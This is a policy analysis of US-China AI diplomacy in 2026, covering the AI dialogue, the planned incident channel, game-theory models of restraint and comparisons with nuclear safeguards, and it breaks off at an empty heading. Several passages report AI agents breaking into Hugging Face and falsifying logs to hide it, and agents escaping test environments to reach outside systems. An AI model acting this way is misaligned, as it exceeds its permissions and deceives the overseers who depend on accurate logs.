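# Governing AI Relations Between the United States and China Through International Institutions

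## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China, which build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, compete over the technology. Since 2023 their governments have also discussed its dangers, though with long gaps between talks. By late November 2026 they had agreed in outline to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build, and no international body oversees the arrangement.

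### The two AI powers and the vocabulary of the subject

An AI power is a state whose companies or agencies can build the most capable AI systems. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Their best products are frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A model loses this status as better ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but is far behind today.

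Training a frontier model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. This number is called training compute and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers sometimes use it as a threshold. Under its AI Act, for example, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Some developers publish a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, so that anyone can run or alter it. DeepSeek released one such open-weight model, R1, in January 2025, and no government can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

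Training also depends on specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones, while Huawei leads the Chinese effort to replace them. The United States uses export controls, national rules that restrict the sale of goods or services abroad, to keep China from getting the best chips. These rules already restricted direct sales to China. On 16 November 2026, the Trump administration announced further curbs on Chinese companies that use American chips through data centres in other countries, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Four days later, President Trump told reporters that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept sending none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said China would make its own chips if American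 companies did not sell to it.

The size of the American lead in AI is a matter of judgement. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Whether China believes this probably matters more to a negotiator than the exact number of months, because a government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

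Several terms for agreements between rivals come from the nuclear age. Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon or capability from spreading to states or groups that lack it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Arms control means limits that rivals agree to place on a weapon or capability they already have. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Verification means checking that another party is keeping a commitment, and New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year for this purpose.

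A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting what the rival may build. In 1988, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. An incident channel, another such measure, is an agreed line and procedure for one government to warn another of a serious AI event. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, gave VOA the example of an autonomous AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country.

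Every agreement also has a scope, which is the systems, activities, actors and events that its rules cover and those it excludes. The EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes systems that serve only military purposes. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. When the US Treasury Secretary speaks of an "SI dialogue", he means an AI dialogue, and the name does not by itself imply machines that surpass humans.

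### From Bletchley to Beijing

In November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration there, alongside the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm and undertook to cooperate on the risks. The declaration was not binding and created no bilateral arrangement between the United States and China. Later that month, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold bilateral talks on AI.

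Officials held those talks in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, lists the subjects as the risks of AI, global governance and other issues of mutual concern. Sun, who works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, believes AI became a standing item between the two governments at that meeting. That is hard to accept, because more than two years then passed without another official dialogue on AI, as his colleague Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no working talks followed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future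 delegations to pair senior officials with people who know the technology.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a trip that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes as the first by an American president since 2017. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention an AI dialogue, and Beijing confirmed it a few days later, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. His statement, as Xinhua reported it in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), included no date or agenda.

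Preparations for the talks lasted through the summer. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that the talks would take place in September and that Bessent would lead the American side. The exact dates, participants and agenda were still undecided. That same month, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for limiting the talks to an exchange of technical good practice on matters such as cyber threats and unreliable systems, and for excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

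### The September talks

Bessent met a Chinese delegation led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. The meeting was officially the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. A spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under that mechanism there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting took place more than two years earlier.

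AI is now discussed in the same forum where treasury and commerce officials negotiate over tariffs and farm purchases, so a breakdown over trade could also end the AI talks. However, the trade consultations had already been held eight times, compared with once for the separate Geneva track.

Little is public about what the officials discussed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks. His two examples, reported in Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), were AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. An incident of the first kind had occurred in July, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models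 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reports, citing Reuters.

### The two texts of September 2026

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate accounts of the outcome instead of a joint statement. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China published its own list of results a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The American fact sheet covers AI in three sentences, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes word for word.

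| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Exchange of views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
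| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one | The countries "agree to establish" one |
| Agencies in charge | None named | None named |
| Events that call for a warning | None named | None named |
| Start date of the channel | None | None |

Each government has committed to one more exchange of views by the end of November and to creating a channel, for which neither gives a date. Neither text requires a government to report an incident or answer a warning, and neither restricts the development, release or use of any AI system.

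The differences in wording are small. A meeting in October would have met the terms of the American text but not the Chinese one. The American verb implies that the dialogue already exists, which fits the September trade talks, and the word "next" in both versions implies that those talks counted as an exchange. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording of the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it kept writing "AI".

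The larger omissions are the same on both sides. Neither government has said which offices will send and receive warnings, or what counts as an incident. An intrusion by a runaway agent would seem to qualify after Bessent's remarks, but a failed safety test inside a company or the theft of a model's weights might or might not. Berkowitz noted at once that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Greek outlet InfoCom made the same point in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), and added that the White House had given no date for the channel to begin work. It also pointed out that the channel and the dialogue are separate provisions, so either could go ahead without the other.

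The AI item in the Chinese text does not identify the organisations responsible or a document they are to produce, although the two governments had discussed the channel only days before. A neighbouring sentence identifies both. Xinhua reported that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". On AI, the governments may have wanted to announce something at the summit and leave the detail to officials, or they may have disagreed about the detail. The public record does not show which.

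Trump said during the September visit that he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in the technology, according to The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, a week before he left for China, Bessent described the arrangement to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report based on his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and in keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the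 two countries.

Bessent's remark about testing goes beyond the two governments' September texts, which mention only risks and benefits. If officials did compare how they examine a model before release, they would be discussing the work of particular laboratories and agencies, which is much more concrete than an exchange of views. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and the Chinese government has published no matching statement. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he described the dialogue as already begun but said the two governments were still establishing the channel.

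The new chip restrictions followed on 16 November, and Beijing warned the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and both were warm in public. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips.

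In practice, the two governments have kept export controls apart from the AI talks, much as MacCarthy and Schonander had advised. The leaders met in Shenzhen three days after a new round of curbs, which is some evidence that the separation can hold. It is less clear whether it would hold if China took countermeasures.

Trump went further on 20 November, back at the White House. He told reporters, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails," and remarked that the technology might be "too super". A report from the American broadcaster NPR, carried by KJZZ, called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would slow American companies and help China. Nobody in the administration explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. On the evidence so far, the announcement marks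 a change in what Trump is willing to say but adds no verifiable commitment to the September texts.

### Whether the dialogue has met and the channel works

Both governments had promised an exchange by the end of November, and VOA reported beforehand that the next round would probably take place around or during the APEC summit. The experts it interviewed thought that a first exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would be enough to show that Washington and Beijing were serious.

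No account of the Shenzhen week confirms that such a session took place. The Straits Times and KJZZ describe the leaders' meeting and its aftermath without mentioning a separate meeting of AI officials, and coverage up to 21 November contains no agenda, delegate list or summary of one. The lack of coverage suggests it may not have happened, since the Chinese Commerce Ministry did announce on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. However, officials may have met without publicity, or in the last days of the month.

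Under a looser reading, the promise was kept. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" in the White House text to mean the leaders' own meeting in November, and Trump and Xi did talk about AI in Shenzhen. Either government could count that conversation as the exchange. A designer of an institution should not, because two presidents cannot compare how laboratories test their models in an hour when trade, Iran and energy are also on the agenda.

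The channel is best treated as agreed but not yet working. Bessent spoke of it as unfinished on 10 November, and nine days later The Straits Times wrote that its scope and operation remained unclear. The newspaper said the two sides had agreed in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism. That is weaker than the September promise to establish one, but it is a reporter's paraphrase and may reflect only the missing details. No government has announced that the channel is open, and no report up to 21 November describes a test or a message sent through it.

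Opinions differ on how much more to expect. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, though he thought dialogue could still help each government understand the risks. Sun Chenghao, speaking to The Straits Times in November, proposed a harder test: whether officials can turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements, so that a president doesn't have to intervene in every dispute.

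The two leaders are next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral golf club in Miami. Both governments announced the meeting in September, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and it would be the leaders' fourth of the year. In coverage up to 21 November, neither side had announced an AI item for it, and Trump gave no date for his joint guardrails. Miami is the last planned meeting of the two leaders before the trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue has so far been part of talks that are currently based on that truce.

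## The jobs a body for managing US-China AI competition would have to do

The September 2026 texts gave the United States and China a dialogue and the promise of an incident channel, but did not specify what the two should achieve. A designer can work that out from the ways the rivalry could do harm. An AI accident in one country could damage computers in the other. A government could mistake an accident, or an attack by criminals, for a deliberate strike. Developers who fear falling behind could cut their safety tests short. Terrorists could misuse a model that either country built. One government could answer the other's technology restrictions with its own, and the quarrel could end the AI talks.

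### Five harms and six jobs

The body would have two jobs in addressing the race to build better models, because rivals can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on which models not to build. It would have one job for each of the other harms.

| Harm | Job | Product | The least each side must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident crosses the border | Warn | A prompt notice of what happened and which systems are at risk | Admission of its own companies' accidents |
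| A government misreads an event as a deliberate attack | Explain | An answer to the other side's questions, with evidence | A quick and honest reply, and a delay before any retaliation |
| A race cuts testing short | Set shared testing practice | A common set of tests and methods | An account of how its developers test, though not their results or weights |
| A race pushes both sides to build systems they cannot control | Agree limits | A rule on what neither side will train or release for now | An option it could have used, and enough access for the other side to check |
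| Third parties misuse a model | Deny third parties | Matching rules on access and security, and alerts about misuse | Control over its own developers' releases |
| Governments retaliate over technology | Settle disputes | Advance notice of a new restriction, and a hearing | A short wait before the restriction takes effect |

According to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta escaped their testing environments within a few months and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A government can warn the other only about such accidents if it knows of them, so warnings depend on a domestic rule that makes companies report them quickly. Sending a warning also involves some embarrassment, since the government admits that a company under its jurisdiction lost control of a product.

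Explaining is harder, because the receiver may not believe the answer. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese participants thought the carrier was now in an ideal position to launch an attack and less exposed to one. A cyber intrusion by an AI agent is even easier to misread, because the victim may not know who sent the agent or whether anyone did. Computer logs would be the natural evidence, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified theirs. A government could therefore give an honest explanation that later proved wrong, so the procedure should allow corrections.

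The case for shared testing practice rests on the pressure that each side's progress puts on the other. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that when several governments act on it, all of them end up less safe. A common set of tests would weaken the excuse that a rival tests less. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a regular technical exchange with no bargaining over concessions. This is about the smallest contribution that would still be useful, and it would not stop a developer from releasing a model that failed a test.

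Stopping such a release would require an agreed limit, which MacCarthy and Schonander would leave until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. It proposes other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Any limit would also need a way to detect cheating.

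The two governments' interests overlap more on third parties. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a project that used AI to find 40,000 potential toxins, some of them known poisons such as the nerve agent VX. Neither government would want a terrorist group to have that capability. Both have also begun to control who can use their best models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes an American licensing system based on export controls and a Chinese move towards requiring the most capable models to stay closed. Each government adopted its controls partly out of fear that the other would use the models to attack it. A joint body would have to redirect some of these controls towards third parties, and China would have to accept that its companies could no longer publish the weights of their strongest models.

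The last job concerns measures the two governments deliberately take against each other. In his July article, MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance, while American officials moved towards blocking Chinese models. A full American ban would also hurt American firms. MacCarthy cites one analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In mid-October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology, and China's foreign ministry objected, according to Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*.

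Neither government is likely to let an outside panel overturn a decision it has justified on security grounds, so advance notice and a hearing are more realistic than a binding ruling. Even this limited process conflicts with the advice to keep export controls out of the AI talks, so a designer may want to assign disputes to a separate trade body.

### Which existing proposals address rivalry

Most published lists of functions for an international AI body have a wider purpose than managing two rivals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling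 inputs such as chips, data and models.

They then judge how much each function would help with four objectives, one of which is managing geopolitical risk. For that objective, they give a clear "yes" only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. They give joint development and wider access a "maybe", since a share in the benefits could persuade states to join a regime, and the other four functions a "no".

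The "no" for safety standards seems too strict if competitive pressure shortens the tests. But a standard that nobody monitors would do little to reassure a worried government, which may explain the rating. The "yes" for controlling inputs also needs a qualification. Ho and colleagues give the existing example of semiconductor export controls, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use against China. Such controls are part of the dispute, and they would reduce the danger to both powers only if the two jointly controlled what reached everyone else.

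LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
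- distribution of benefits or access

| Job | Closest function in Ho and colleagues | Closest model in LawAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | None | Stabilisation and emergency response |
| Explain | None | Stabilisation and emergency response |
| Set shared testing practice | Set safety norms and standards | Coordination of policy and regulation |
| Agree limits | Monitor compliance | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
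| Deny third parties | Control inputs | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Settle disputes | None | None |

The table has no row for political consensus-building because it is a forum where the rivals could negotiate any of the six jobs. Joint research and the distribution of benefits address a different problem, which is that much of the world lacks the money and expertise to use or study advanced AI. They would be worthwhile even if the United States and China were allies.

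Scientific consensus-building is a borderline case. It could give the two powers a shared understanding of the dangers, which affects how much each has to gain from restraint, but it wouldn't settle any dispute between them. One critic LawAI cites doubts that the field is ready for it, because the usual model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, came after almost two decades of multilateral assessments. The review also describes a proposed Global AI Observatory that would keep a standardised database of incidents. This resembles the warning job, but researchers can learn from a public record months later, whereas a government under attack needs a private message within hours.

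More recent proposals also mix the two kinds of work. The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which newsletter writer Bill Bishop drafted with OpenAI's Astra model, includes crisis notification, technical exchanges, and shared terms and measurements, all of which fit the six jobs. Its first agenda also includes employment disruption, which could hurt workers in both countries whether or not their governments compete. A designer could leave such topics to other forums with little loss.

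Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three whole regimes: non-proliferation, a system based on verification, and an international monopoly on the technology. They conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible. A monopoly would end the race between the two powers instead of managing it, so it would require far more of them than any of the six jobs.

### Two games and what detection is worth

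Whether the United States and China would cooperate depends on what each expects to gain. Two simple models from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, illustrate this. In both, each state chooses either to restrain itself by keeping to agreed tests and limits or to race. The payoffs are illustrative, and a higher number means a better result for that state.

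| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It restrains itself and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival shows restraint gets 4 points for racing and 3 for restraint. A state whose rival races gets 1 for racing and 0 for restraint. Racing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it dominant. Both states race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

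An agreement can change this if a cheat risks discovery. Suppose that both states have promised restraint and one considers cheating. With probability d, the other state catches it in time and starts racing too, which leaves the cheat with 1. Otherwise the cheat gets 4. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d.

Keeping the promise yields 3, and cheating yields 4 − 3d on average, where d is the chance of discovery. Cheating therefore yields less when d exceeds 1/3. If d is 1/2, for example, cheating yields an average of 2.5.

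The threshold of one in three depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. Let W be that payoff, R the payoff when both sides restrain themselves and L the payoff when both race. Restraint holds when d exceeds (W − R) / (W − L). If W is 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

Cheating must also be discovered early enough for the other state to respond. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) models two rivals that first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries and then choose repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, verification deters less as AGI seems to get closer, because little time remains to punish cheating. This amounts to a fall in d in the simpler game. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, but only detection deters a state that cheats to reach AGI first. The paper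 also finds that a government with no clear view of its own industry cannot prove its compliance. The reporting rules that a warning system needs would therefore also help states show that they are complying with limits.

In two other models from RAND, an American research organisation, the result seems to depend mainly on the perceived danger of the technology. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of acceleration, the countries tend to accelerate. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off game between the United States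 and China that ends in mutual sabotage. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes matters worse. The prospects improve only when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or a loss of control.

### When trust is the obstacle

If the shared danger is great enough, a state may prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) think global competition over AI looks more like this than like a race. In their comparison, catching the stag partly means avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects the assumption that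 a state gains by racing no matter what its rival does.

In this game, each state does best by matching the other. If the other state holds back, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 3. If the other races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. Let p be the probability that the other state will hold back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4p, and racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A state that puts the probability at 70 per cent should therefore hold back, while one that puts it at 60 per cent should race, even though both prefer mutual restraint.

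A joint body could help even without the power to punish. It could raise p by giving each government evidence of what the other is doing. It could also reduce the harm from misplaced trust by giving early warning of a breach. If that warning lets a state catch up quickly, so that showing restraint alone is worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

### Whether the leader and the follower play the same game

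In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the website Just Security two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later, argues that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. In a prisoner's dilemma, the first claim depends on the second, because if cheating can't be detected, a state whose rival complies gets a payoff of 4 by cheating and 3 by complying. In an assurance game, the audits would mainly make each state more confident in the other.

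An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives another reason for restraint. It argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation would let both powers obtain transformative AI at around the same time and so preserve the balance between them. But this will not appeal to a state that expects to tip the balance in its own favour.

Both games give the two players identical payoffs, but in reality one country leads and the other follows. An American government that expects a decisive win would put a very high value on racing alone. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) also stresses how much AI could add to a state's power. If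 racing alone were worth 10, even a three-in-four chance of catching a cheat would not make restraint worthwhile.

The belief behind that number has many critics. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that a lead may not last long enough to be decisive.

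More recent estimates measure the lead in months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China about six months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times its computing power for AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, concluded from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six to seven months but argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they learn from American models and methods. Without that learning, it estimates, the gap would be 13 to 14 months. It concludes that limits on inputs such as compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer testing before release might even widen it.

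If ChinaTalk is right, the United States would get a payoff above 0 from restraining itself alone. If that payoff were above 1, the country would do better to hold back even if China raced, so racing would no longer be its dominant strategy. The estimate is uncertain, though, and a cautious president may prefer to rely on the lead he already has. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people she met on a visit to Washington wanted a larger lead before slowing down but could not say how large. She attributes this more to anxiety about China than to measured capabilities. A government that never considers its lead sufficient will keep racing, however far ahead it is on benchmarks.

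China has the opposite problem, since mutual restraint could lock it into second place. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies believe rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off, and that policymakers seem to agree. They therefore see less danger in continuing and still hope to narrow the gap. In the prisoner's dilemma, if China values mutual restraint at 2 instead of 3, the chance of catching it cheating must exceed 2/3 before it will comply. If it values mutual restraint at 1, the same as a race, no amount of detection will make it comply.

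Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that China will reject a deal that keeps it permanently behind. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle Chinese AI unless both sides slow down. The threat works by making a race worse for China. If it lowered China's payoff for racing from 1 to 0 while the payoff for mutual restraint stayed at 1, a chance of detection above 3/4 would again be enough. But China could treat the threat as another hostile restriction and retaliate, which is the harm the sixth job is meant to contain.

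The commentary in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, predicts that reaction. It warns that China would respond to pressure by strengthening its own technology, and that Washington could then see a new threat and add more restrictions. Yet the commentary accepts "reciprocal constraints" in principle and objects to rules that would make the present gap permanent. An offer along those lines would have to make restraint more valuable to China, perhaps through limits that bind the leading country first or expire on a fixed date. Both governments must find compliance worthwhile, so detection must be good enough for the one that is harder to satisfy.

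These payoffs matter much more for limits than for warnings. A government that reports a runaway agent gives up some secrecy, but its companies can keep building. The Indian Express rates incident management the most feasible area for cooperation, followed by common evaluation methods. The Global Times commentary also begins with incident reporting and tests for agents that exceed their permissions. The two sides could start incident reporting and shared testing while each still expected to win the race, provided the tests did not reveal how far ahead or behind their best unreleased models were.

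## How this differs from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

Many proposals for an international AI body are based on the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The United States and China can both already train frontier models, so most of what each wants from the other has little to do with stopping the spread of a capability. Only one of a joint body's jobs, keeping dangerous models from third parties, would be non-proliferation in the ordinary sense.

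### A bargain between five states and the rest

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons.

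The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out an exchange in its first articles. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all members to sharing equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

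The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more precise about safeguards than about disarmament. A non-nuclear state that joins must start negotiating its safeguards agreement at once and bring it into force within 18 months. Article VI, which covers the arms race and disarmament, sets no limit on warheads and no deadline beyond "an early date". The treaty therefore did little to restrain the competition between Washington and Moscow.

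Supplier controls support the bargain. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. Exporting countries later agreed on more detailed lists of controlled items through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A state that refuses inspection loses access to most of the legal market, and some proposals would make access to AI chips depend on inspection in the same way.

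Any member may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device three years later.

### Why safeguards can count

A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of a rare material, which gives inspectors something to measure. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, such as ordinary reactor fuel. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

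Inspectors also need to know how fast a state could use diverted material. The agency estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts if the necessary factories were ready.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Unused compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks |
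| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 3 to 12 months |

An alarm is of little use once the conversion is finished, so material near the top of the table needs checking more often than material near the bottom.

The basic method is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 50 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 81 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than a significant quantity. A state might try to hide the gap by replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or by borrowing material from another site during the inspection. The agency uses seals and cameras to make such tricks harder.

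Bookkeeping works less well at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Critics have long doubted that the agency could detect a diversion from such a plant in time.

Undeclared nuclear material is even harder to find. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

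### The comparison point by point

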